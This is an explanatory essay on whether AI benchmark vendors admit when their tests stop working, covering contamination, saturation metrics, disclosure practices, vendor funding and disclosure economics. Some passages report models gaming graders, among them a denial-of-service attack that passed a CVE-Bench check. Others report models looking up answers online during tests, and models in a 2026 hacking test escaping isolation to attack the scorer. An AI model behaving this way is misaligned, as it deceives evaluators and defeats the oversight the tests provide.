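# Do AI test vendors say when their own tests have stopped working?

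## How an AI test stops working

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Universities, nonprofits, companies and AI developers all build them. A test vendor is any organisation that builds or runs AI tests and gains income, customers or funding from them. Benchmarks stop working, sometimes within two years of release, and the vendor is often the best placed to notice. A vendor may lose income, customers or funding if it announces that its test has failed, but if it keeps quiet, buyers, regulators and researchers go on relying on scores that no longer mean much. People disagree about what vendors do in this situation, and the answer depends partly on what counts as failure and what counts as admitting it.

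Benchmarks have strongly influenced AI research, and lawmakers have adopted them too. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, links the long slump in AI funding after 1987 to a speech-to-text benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA. The AI systems of the day could not beat plain statistical methods on it. In 2012 a neural network revived the field by winning on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. New benchmarks for language models now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity". *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists the European Union's AI Act and a proposed Chinese AI law among the rules that make benchmarks a standard tool.

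Suppose a vendor writes 500 bookkeeping questions, each of which describes a small company's year and asks for its taxable profit. These questions are the tasks. The grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether an answer is correct. In this example, it is a short program that compares the model's figure with an answer key. A model that gets 405 questions right scores 81%. The vendor publishes the scores as a leaderboard, which ranks the models. It may also keep questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. These secret questions are called a held-out set.

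### Contamination, gaming and faulty grading

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a student posts the bookkeeping questions and their answers on a study forum, and a developer's web crawler copies the forum. The developer's next model reproduces the answers from memory and its score jumps, though its bookkeeping is no better. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key, so that nobody can tell them apart by their marks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark design, describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith, partly because long effort on a popular benchmark favours techniques that happen to suit it.

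Angulo and colleagues use the word more broadly than most. They apply it whenever information about the answers reaches the model other than through the skill being tested. They distinguish five ways this can happen, and the table shows how each applies to the bookkeeping test.

| Route | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The questions themselves get into the training data | Keeping the questions secret |
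| Derivative | The vendor adapted the questions from a published casebook, and the casebook is in the training data | Questions that no single published source answers |
| Temporal | A question asks for a forecast of a company's profit, but the real accounts came out before training ended | Questions about events after the end of training |
| Distributional | The questions are new but follow a template that is very common in the training data | Changing names and figures, then comparing the scores |
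| Acquired | The model finds the answers online during the test | Cutting off the network and reading the logs |

Keeping questions secret closes only the direct route to contamination, so a vendor that answers every worry about contamination by pointing to its held-out set has dealt with only one of the five routes. The vendor may also be unable to tell whether a model has been contaminated. When a developer releases neither a model's weights nor its training data, outside probing cannot rule out that the questions got into the training data, and Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an honest entry in their proposed disclosure form. They also had two outside coders review 41 documents, about half of them releases from seven organisations and the rest evaluation papers. None addressed all five routes. The coders agreed poorly on many items, mostly because they differed over when an item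 applied, so the audit's finer percentages deserve little weight.

Gameability is how easily a model can get a high score without the skill that the test is meant to measure. If the bookkeeping grader accepts any reply that contains the right figure, a model can get full marks by listing every plausible figure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes real cases from the logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a particular security flaw in a server. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, and the grader passed them. Successes of this kind appeared in at least 4.8% of the logs. On two other tests, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each type of cheating that the centre found accounted for 0.3% of logs or less. These figures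 are lower bounds, but cheating at a rate of 0.3% or less would change a ranking only where the leading models are already very close.

A model with web access can also look up the answers. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the testing company Scale AI caught models doing this. When the company blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Angulo and colleagues distinguish look-ups, which give the model information about the correct answer, from tricks on the grader, which only change how the model's reply is marked. The two problems need different repairs, because cutting off the network stops look-ups but doesn't fix a grader that rewards a list of guesses.

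Even the organisation running a test can have trouble telling which of these happened. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, at first reported that the models had reached an answer key. Independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scorer.

Faulty grading can make a test stop working even if the model doesn't game it. If the bookkeeping answer key follows last year's depreciation rules, for example, every model that applies the current rules loses marks. Such errors are common in well-known tests. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a re-examination of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, which found errors in 6.49% of all questions and in 57% of the virology questions analysed. If a multiple-choice test's key is wrong for 6.5% of the questions,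 a model that answers every question correctly scores 93.5%, and a higher score suggests that the model has learned the key's mistakes. A language model used as the grader adds its own errors, and using a different grader can change the ranking.

### Saturation, and how to measure it

A test is saturated when the best models score near its maximum and their scores no longer show which model is better. If the five leading models all get between 488 and 492 of the bookkeeping questions right, their order on the leaderboard is mostly luck. A saturated test is not necessarily defective. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that models that converge near the top of a sound test may simply have mastered the task. In that case the vendor has good news to report, even though the test is no longer useful for ranking those models.

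The same study gives a formula for how saturated a test is. The formula uses only the number of tasks *n*, the best score *s₁* and the fifth-best score *s₅*, with the scores written as fractions.

1. Shrink the number of tasks to an effective test size, n_eff = n^0.5, the square root of *n*.
2. Estimate how much the gap between first and fifth could vary by chance. This is its standard error: SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff ].
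3. Divide the actual gap by that figure: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Compute the index, exp(−R²).

The index lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the leaders are tied, because R is then zero, and it falls quickly towards 0 as the gap between them outgrows the chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low for values from 0.01 up to 0.3, high from 0.7 up to 0.9, and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 81% on the bookkeeping test and the fifth-best scores 77%. The middle column below applies the formula. The right-hand column leaves out the square root and uses all 500 tasks.

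| | n_eff = 500^0.5 | n_eff = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective test size | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.2 points | 2.6 points |
| R, for a gap of 4 points | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| Index, exp(−R²) | about 0.90 | about 0.09 |

So whether the same scores make the test saturated depends on one exponent, which is a convention. For 500 independent questions, textbook sampling theory would use all 500, but Akhtar and colleagues shrink the number to keep test size from dominating the index. The choice of exponent matters just as much for real tests. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Its index is 0.92, but with the full *n* it would be about 0.14. LiveBench, a regularly updated general test, would go from 0.99 to about 0.70 and stay just inside the high band.

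The verdict also depends on which rule is used. The study includes a conventional significance rule, which treats two scores as statistically alike if the gap between them is below 1.96 standard errors. At full size, the gap on the bookkeeping test is 1.55 standard errors, so the leaders are still tied by this rule, although the index of 0.09 places the test in the low band. The verdict can also change as new models arrive. If a new model scores 90% next month and fifth place moves up to 78%, the index under the original formula drops from 0.90 to 0.29 and the test looks useful again.

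A vendor therefore has some choice about when to say a test has stopped working, and can defend either speaking up or waiting with respectable statistics. A critic who accuses a vendor of failing to disclose that a test is saturated has to name the threshold and the date the test crossed it. The vendor has much less choice with a faulty answer key, because the key is wrong from the start and any delay in disclosure is counted from when somebody shows the vendor the error.

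Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They first identified 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps in the range of test types. Twenty-three annotators recorded each test's properties and top five scores.

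Of the 60 tests, 29 showed high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band. The saturated share was 42.9% among tests less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old. That difference is not statistically significant, and because it comes from comparing different tests at one moment, it cannot show how fast any single test became saturated. Saturation was nonetheless common among tests of every age that developers were still using to advertise their models. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes the number of tasks.

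Keeping a test private made no measurable difference to whether it saturated. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) make the stronger claim that private test sets do not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to exclude a moderate benefit. Keeping a test private helps keep its answers out of training data, but it cannot stop models from getting better at the task. The annotators also found published reports of quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, for 40 of the 60 tests.

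A test can have a high index even if models have not mastered it. The formula uses the best score so far in place of a fixed ceiling, which is how LiveBench reached 0.99 with its leaders at about 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reused the index to compare types of task. The mathematics tests with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. On most writing tests the best model was well short of the maximum, yet all but one of these tests were highly saturated. Majumdar's explanation is that writing prompts leave out things that determine what counts as good, such as the reader's taste, and no model can recover them. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the leaders bunch together below the ceiling, and they admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. A stagnant test can become useful again after a technical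 advance, as the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI did, so a vendor that waits before retiring one may be right.

### Degrees of disclosure

The mildest way for a vendor to admit a failure is to publish a correction note, in which it names a faulty task or grader that it has repaired and adjusts the scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published one dated 23 January 2026 in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, its page for the hardest part of a set of advanced mathematics problems. It had found that one maths problem had a defective grader and another had a mistake in its wording. It regraded the old answers to the first, reran the stronger models on the second, and listed the models whose results it had adjusted.

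A version change goes further, because users then know not to mix old scores with new ones. It may alter only the test conditions. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with and moved from version 1.0 to 1.1. A version change may also repair or remove tasks, and when the owner replaces some or all of them with new ones, it is a refresh. However, an owner can present a repair as an upgrade and never mention what was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, by contrast, reports that 42% of problems had errors and that the corrected version, dated 12 June 2026, has 338 problems, down from 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) added that models ranked similarly but scored higher across the board, so readers knew how to reinterpret the old scores.

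An owner who issues a stated caveat leaves the test in place but warns that its scores are unreliable in some respect. A month before the new version came out, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. A caveat takes little effort to publish and can appear while the facts are still uncertain, but it also lets people go on citing the scores.

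Deprecation is a public statement that a test, or part of it, should no longer be used to evaluate models. For example, OpenAI announced that it had stopped evaluating models on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. San Joaquin and colleagues compare a deprecation notice to the retraction of a scientific paper. They want it to be published where the test first appeared, with reasons and guidance on how to interpret past results. They would let outside bodies issue the notice if the test's owner does not.

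An owner withdraws a test by taking its tasks or leaderboard offline, or by no longer running it. This is the most drastic step, but it can leave readers with the least information. If a leaderboard disappears without explanation, its old scores remain in papers and product announcements without a warning. By contrast, Epoch AI kept its superseded FrontierMath page online, with "v1, old" in the title and a list of corrections.

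## Who pays for AI tests

A vendor's potential losses from announcing that its test has stopped working depend on how it is funded. Some vendors charge AI developers for each evaluation, and some sell subscriptions to companies that are choosing a model. Others give a test away to attract customers for another product, or rely on grants, taxes or university salaries.

### Evaluations sold by the vote

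Arena runs a leaderboard that AI developers routinely cite when they launch a model. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry method, which resembles the rating system for chess players. Because visitors write the prompts, Arena has no fixed set of tasks and is not strictly a benchmark, but people use its rankings as they use benchmark scores.

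The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and earned nothing for two and a half years, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an article by the analyst Jan-Erik Asplund published by the investment-research firm Sacra. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, announced its first paid product, AI Evaluations. Buyers get a detailed analysis of how voters judged a model, samples of the underlying feedback and a committed delivery date. Sacra reports that customers pay by the number of votes, prompts and "battles" (head-to-head comparisons) they use.

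Arena's sales grew quickly. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) puts its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, at $30 million in December 2025. In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million, or about $8.3 million a month. He acknowledged to TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so sales may differ from month to month. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) again gives annualised revenue as more than $100 million, so it is unclear whether sales had grown since June.

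Sacra infers from the speed of this growth that the early revenue came from a small number of AI developers and large enterprises. Developers can use Arena to try out models before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of 30 April 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. The developer supplies an unreleased model, and Arena shows it to voters under an anonymous label.
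2. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the model first.
3. Arena gives the developer the results privately. It also shares conversation data to help the developer improve the model.
4. Arena takes the model down. If the developer later releases it, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

A developer may test several variants in this way and release only one. Arena has a stricter rule for models that are already public. Once testing has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

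Arena therefore ranks companies that also pay it. This partly resembles the issuer-pays arrangement of most credit rating, in which a company pays the agency that rates it, but AI developers pay Arena for private analysis and appear on the public leaderboard for free. At the launch, LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Sacra argues that the business depends on people believing this promise, since evaluations from a pay-to-play leaderboard would be worth little. It also lists Arena's ranking of its own customers as a risk to the company.

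Sacra's argument gives Arena a good reason not to sell rankings. It is less reassuring about whether Arena would disclose a failure of the test itself, because the same voters supply both the free leaderboard and the paid product. If Arena announced that their votes no longer reflected model quality, it would devalue both, and customers who pay by use could cut their spending at once. Arena's investors have even more at stake. They valued the company at up to 31 times its annualised revenue, so most of what they paid for is future sales. Arena's policy has detailed conditions for removing a model from the leaderboard but none for suspending the leaderboard, although the company has publicly logged changes to its method since July 2025.

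Newer products may reduce this dependence. In Arena's Agent Mode, models carry out longer tasks with tools such as web search, and Sacra reports that the company scores them on evidence such as confirmed success and user corrections. Another product, Max, chooses a model for each prompt, but it was trained on the votes, so it would choose less well if they became less reliable.

Customers also have alternatives to Arena. Like Arena, Design Arena combines a free public product with private evaluations for AI developers, and Sacra estimates that it reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July. The Next Web, however, wrote in June that Arena had no direct competitor left after the start-up Yupp closed in March 2026.

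### Subscriptions and private benchmarking

Artificial Analysis compares models on ability, price and speed. Much of its website is free. Its pricing page lists a subscription with data downloads and industry reports for $417 a month per seat. Larger organisations negotiate a price for a package that adds workshops, advice and custom benchmarking. Under the independence policy on the same page, model providers "cannot pay for results, methodology changes, or listing on the website".

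In Latent Space's interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, described two main groups of customers. Enterprises buy standard reports on questions such as whether to rent chips or pay a provider to run a model. Companies that build AI products buy private tests of what they have built. Artificial Analysis therefore also earns money from companies in the industry it ranks, but some of its income comes from buyers who want accurate rankings and have no model to promote. The founders did not say how much each group pays.

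They also described a precaution against developers giving Artificial Analysis private access to a better model than the public gets. The company opens accounts that developers cannot trace to it and repeats its tests as an ordinary customer. It tells developers that it does this, and Hill-Smith said none had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot manipulate the results. The precaution protects the scores from dishonest developers, but it does not detect saturated tests or faulty answer keys.

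Artificial Analysis can stop using a test without losing its main product. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 others as "Legacy Evaluations". Outsiders made many of these, so the company can drop them without rejecting its own work. Hill-Smith said in the interview that when developers aim at a popular test, the only remedy is to build new ones. Subscribers who pay for current comparisons presumably want the company to build new tests. The company has more to lose if someone finds a fault in how it combines the tests, or in the tests it now writes itself.

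The independence policy forbids payment but does not cover other kinds of influence. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index, which combines three "partner-contributed and open benchmarks" on finding and fixing security flaws. IBM and NVIDIA, which both develop AI models, are among the launch partners. A company that contributes a test helps decide what the index measures, even though it has not paid for a result. If that test stopped working, Artificial Analysis would have to criticise a partner's work in public to say so.

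Artificial Analysis also has investors with other interests in AI, including the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses his investment.

### Tests that advertise training data

Scale AI, Mercor, Surge AI and Datacurve sell human work to AI developers, who use it to train models. The work includes labelling data, writing difficult tasks and grading models' answers. Datacurve specialises in programming. Asplund reports that Mercor charges $60 to $200 an hour for work by doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. For companies like these, a public test is a form of advertising. Scale AI, for example, created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

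Data sales bring in far more than evaluation does:

| Company | Annualised revenue | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026 | Sacra's estimate |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | Not given | Sacra's estimate |
| Arena | Over $100 million | October 2026 | Company statement |
| Design Arena | $60 million | July 2026 | Sacra's estimate |

Suppose a data company employs accountants to write training exercises and publishes the bookkeeping test of 500 questions to advertise their work. When the best model scores 40%, the test shows developers a weakness that they can pay the company to fix. Once every leading model scores 98%, the test no longer works as an advertisement, so the company has a commercial reason to publish a harder one. It loses no fees from the old test, which was free. A faulty answer key is much more awkward, because the same accountants write the exercises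 that the company sells, and a customer who hears about errors in the test will wonder whether the exercises have errors too.

Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* similarly contrasts Surge and Mercor, whose public tests help them sell other things, with Arena, whose leaderboard is the asset its customers must trust. But the two kinds of business overlap. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which also help developers refine their models. Arena's customers get conversation data as well as scores, and might still pay for the data if they stopped believing the ranking.

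Scale AI has moved in the opposite direction, launching SEAL Showdown in September 2025, a public leaderboard based on votes from people in more than 100 countries. A product manager told Bloomberg that the voters are unpaid and see free access to expensive models as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Three months earlier, Meta, which develops its own models, had invested in Scale AI at a valuation of $29 billion. Scale AI therefore has a shareholder that, like its customers, has a direct interest in how models rank.

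### FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI commissioned

A developer can also pay somebody to write a new test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI published in November 2024. The first version of the accompanying paper did not mention the funding. Epoch AI revised the paper about six weeks later, on 20 December 2024, to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored around 2%.

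Few people noticed the acknowledgement until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. The post also reported that some mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

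OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see most of the problems and their solutions. It agreed verbally with Epoch AI not to train models on them. Epoch AI said it would hold out the solutions to a further portion so that it could check OpenAI's results. But OpenAI announced its score before Epoch AI had run its own test of o3, so readers in December had to rely on OpenAI's figure.

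This episode shows that a contract can delay disclosure even when the vendor would prefer to speak. OpenAI had a say in when the public learned of its role, and the news came out on the day the company had a result to advertise. A contract could also restrict what a vendor says about faulty problems. There is no evidence in this episode that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its money changed a score.

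A commission gives a vendor different incentives to admit flaws in a test than a fee for each use does. The developer pays the vendor to write the problems, so the vendor doesn't lose a monthly income if they turn out to be flawed, though it may lose the next commission. Epoch AI has other work to fall back on, including grant-funded research and a public hub that combines results from its own tests with those from outside sources. The hub's value to readers depends on Epoch AI's judgement about which tests deserve attention, so a frank correction could help its reputation there. Epoch AI reported FrontierMath's errors in 2026 despite the commission.

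### Safety evaluators, charities and governments

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not develop, often under contract to the developer. One such evaluator, Apollo Research, looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. It started in 2023 with philanthropic grants and has since tested models for their developers, including o1 for OpenAI before its release in 2024. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

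An evaluator of this kind sells skilled work on a particular model and can write new tests for the next one. It has no subscription or leaderboard to lose if an old test fails. But it needs repeat work and early access to models, which only a few developers can offer. Admitting that a past test missed dangerous behaviour could put both at risk, because it would call into question a safety report that the customer had already published.

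METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for measuring the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. It relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still depends on the companies for access, because it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

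ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, also depends on donors. In 2024 its founders ran a competition to solve the first version of the test, with a prize pool of more than $1 million. Offering a prize for beating a test commits its owner to recognising when someone succeeds. Donors support ARC Prize because its puzzles show what models cannot yet do, so when models master one version, it has a reason to raise money for a harder one. But its name and public identity are tied to one family of puzzles, so evidence that the whole format measured the wrong thing would hurt it far more than a high score on one version.

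Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Britain started its AI Security Institute in 2023, under another name, with an initial £100 million, and the United States funds CAISI through NIST. These institutes do not sell scores, so they lose no revenue when a test fails. But they answer to ministers or officials who can change their budgets and priorities, and a failed test may embarrass a government that has relied on it. They have also depended on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models.

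### Universities and AI developers

University researchers wrote many of the best-known benchmarks. A team led from Berkeley made MMLU, and one led from Princeton made the original SWE-bench. These researchers are rewarded mainly with citations, which help them win jobs and grants. A benchmark that has stopped working still earns citations, because researchers cite it when they criticise it or explain why they have replaced it. But nobody pays for maintenance. The student who built the test may have graduated, and correcting an answer key earns less credit than publishing a new benchmark. Running the test on new models also costs money, and *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that rising costs have made it hard for academic laboratories to reproduce developers' results. A university team that cannot afford to run its own test may be slow to learn that the test has stopped working.

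AI developers also publish tests. OpenAI, for example, released GDPval, a test of office work, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version of it. Developers make their money from models and earn little or nothing from the tests, but the scores matter a great deal in marketing. Hill-Smith recalled that Google, wanting a figure that would put Gemini 1.0 Ultra ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, gave the model 32 worked examples for every topic in MMLU. When a developer retires its own test, the company leading the ranking loses a familiar way to advertise its progress, whether that company is the developer or a competitor. The developer has no general financial reason to keep a test going after it has stopped working, but the timing of an announcement may suit its next product.

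### Income at risk when a test fails

The table separates income that depends on a particular test from income that depends on a reputation for testing well. None of the organisations publishes what it would lose, so the entries for lost income are inferences from how each one makes money.

| Vendor | Main payer | Tied to one test | Tied to a reputation for good testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | AI developers and enterprises | High: the same voters supply the leaderboard and the paid evaluations | High: customers must believe it is neutral |
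| Artificial Analysis | Enterprises and AI companies | Low for any single test, higher for the combined index | High: subscribers pay for its judgement |
| Scale AI, Mercor, Surge, Datacurve | AI developers buying data | Low: the test is an advertisement | Moderate: errors reflect on the data they sell |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI for FrontierMath, grants for other work | Low once the sponsor has paid, apart from future commissions | High |
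| Apollo Research | AI developers and grant-makers | Low: it can write new tests | High: it needs repeat contracts and access |
| METR | Donors | Moderate: its measure of task length is its best-known product | High |
| ARC Prize | Donors | Low for one version, high for the puzzle format | High |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Low | Moderate: budgets depend on political support |
| Universities | Employers and grant-makers, who reward citations | Low | Moderate |
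| AI developers | Customers for their models | Low in direct income, sometimes high in publicity | Low: they mainly sell models |

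## The case that selling a test discourages admitting its failure

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they report that the competitive and corporate setting of benchmarks "discourages thorough self-critique". Researchers gain more from publishing a new model than from evaluating one carefully, and benchmarking has itself become an industry.

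The review also describes how hard it is for a new benchmark to displace a famous one. It cites a study of 3,765 benchmarks, of which only a small minority came into wide use. An owner who retires a well-known test may therefore be unable to replace it.

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that test owners may resist deprecating a test to protect their earlier work, internal tools and reputation. AI developers also have little reason to want a test retired if their models do well on it, because retiring it interrupts the leaderboard, casts doubt on the developer's past claims and complicates its publicity. So the customers who know a test best may prefer the vendor to say nothing. Because no regulation requires anyone to re-examine old tests, San Joaquin and colleagues expect flawed ones to stay in use.

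Both papers base their arguments on incentives, and neither counts how often vendors disclosed a failure. San Joaquin and colleagues cite the European review for their point about owners, but the review's point is more general and mostly concerns researchers and developers who use benchmarks to promote models. The review also notes that scientists in general have little incentive to disclose weaknesses. If so, an academic who makes no money from a test might be as reluctant as a company to admit that it has failed, and selling tests would explain little of that reluctance. Economists have a more exact account of when a seller withholds bad news.

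### Why silence should not work

In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news. Grossman (1981) gives the example, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, of a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie.

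Suppose a seller labels a box as holding at least six apples. A buyer can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer assumes that it is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does better by stating the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the best goods disclose first, and each disclosure makes buyers think worse of the sellers who are still silent. Grossman showed that it happens even with a single seller, as long as buyers expect the worst that is consistent with the label.

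The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeping test of 500 questions. If customers know that the vendor has checked the answer key, and the vendor says only that at least 400 answers are right, they should conclude that 100 are wrong. If the vendor says nothing, they should assume the key is worthless. Grossman deliberately favored the silent seller by assuming that it would never meet the same customers again, and found that staying silent still didn't help it.

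Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* with a salesman who can withhold any of several facts he knows about a product. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means treating every missing fact as very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything that matters to the purchase.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A customer who reads one page about the bookkeeping test might learn that qualified accountants wrote it and that its questions are secret, but not how many answers are wrong. A sceptical customer would allow for this on average but still could not tell a good test from a bad one with an equally attractive page.

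Unravelling requires that the seller cannot lie, that customers can easily check its statements after the sale, and that they know it has the information. The last two conditions often do not hold for AI tests. An outsider cannot easily check a statement about secret questions, and few customers know whether a vendor has audited its answer key. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore the case where the buyer cannot.

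### Sellers who may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. The answer, as Dye (2017) explains in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, is that some sellers have no private information about their product and cannot prove that they have none. Buyers then cannot assume that a silent seller is withholding bad news, because an honest seller with nothing to report is silent too. A seller with bad enough news can therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell it from an uninformed one.

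The apple boxes show how much protection this gives. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and buyers pay $1 for each apple they expect and believe the seller has counted with probability *p*. A seller who has counted stays silent if the box holds fewer than *t* apples.

1. A box whose seller has not counted holds 50 apples on average.
2. A seller who has counted and stays silent has *t*/2 apples on average. Such sellers make up a fraction *t*/100 of those who have counted.
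3. The price of an unlabelled box is the average over both groups: [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)].
4. A seller with exactly *t* apples gets the same price either way, so this average must equal *t*. Solving the equation gives t = 100√(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the seller has counted | A seller who has counted stays silent below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 apples |
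| 99% | 9 apples |
| 90% | 24 apples |
| 50% | 41 apples |
| 20% | 47 apples |

Even a 1% chance that a seller hasn't counted the apples is enough to keep sellers with fewer than nine quiet. When the chance is 50%, a seller who stays quiet about an empty box can sell it for $41, so the sellers with the worst boxes gain the most from silence. Buyers don't overpay on average, because they pay too much for the bad boxes and too little for those whose honest sellers never counted.

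A vendor that has never audited its test has no failure to report. Customers cannot distinguish its silence from that of a vendor that has audited its test and found it faulty, so the second vendor can hide the failure by saying nothing. News of a faulty test also reduces future sales, which gives AI vendors a reason for silence that Dye's managers lacked.

*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise concludes that managers disclose only part of what they know when investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding bad news. Dye's later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, gave investors some chance of learning whether a firm had received information. The more likely they were to learn this, the worse the news had to be before the firm withheld it. This suggests that to weaken the position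 of a silent AI test seller, customers would need to know that an audit had taken place, even if they did not yet know its result.

### How much a profit-seeking certifier reveals

Test vendors resemble certifiers, which inspect other people's products and decide what to tell the public. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no competitors. In a range of settings, the certifier earns most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Buyers then learn very little, but the certifier can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

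A saturated AI test gives much the same information as Lizzeri's minimal standard. If developers mainly want proof that their models meet a minimum standard, a vendor without competitors could keep selling a saturated test for some time. But real AI leaderboards publish detailed scores and attract attention because they rank models, so Lizzeri's result applies to them only loosely. Lizzeri's model also concerns what a certifier reveals about other firms' products, not whether it discloses faults in its own, such as a broken answer key.

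Related models suggest that the firms being tested may also be content with coarse information. In DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), sellers choose their own tests and decide whether to publish the results, and simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, found that a certifier that maximises its profit leaves some sellers uninformed, which creates the conditions under which Dye's argument applies. Ignorance in a market may therefore result from how certifiers make money.

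### An illustration with invented figures

The figures in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a vendor discovers that its answer key is seriously wrong. If it stays silent, the test will earn another $3.0 million. If it discloses the fault, many customers leave and the test earns only $0.5 million. If it stays silent and outsiders expose the fault, the vendor loses $8 million through cancelled contracts and damage to its other products.

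Let *q* be the chance that outsiders expose the vendor while the test is still on sale. In millions of dollars, silence is worth 3.0 − 8*q* on average and disclosure is worth 0.5, so the vendor does better to stay silent if *q* is below about 31%. Silence is worth $2.2 million at a 10% chance of exposure, but loses $0.2 million at 40%.

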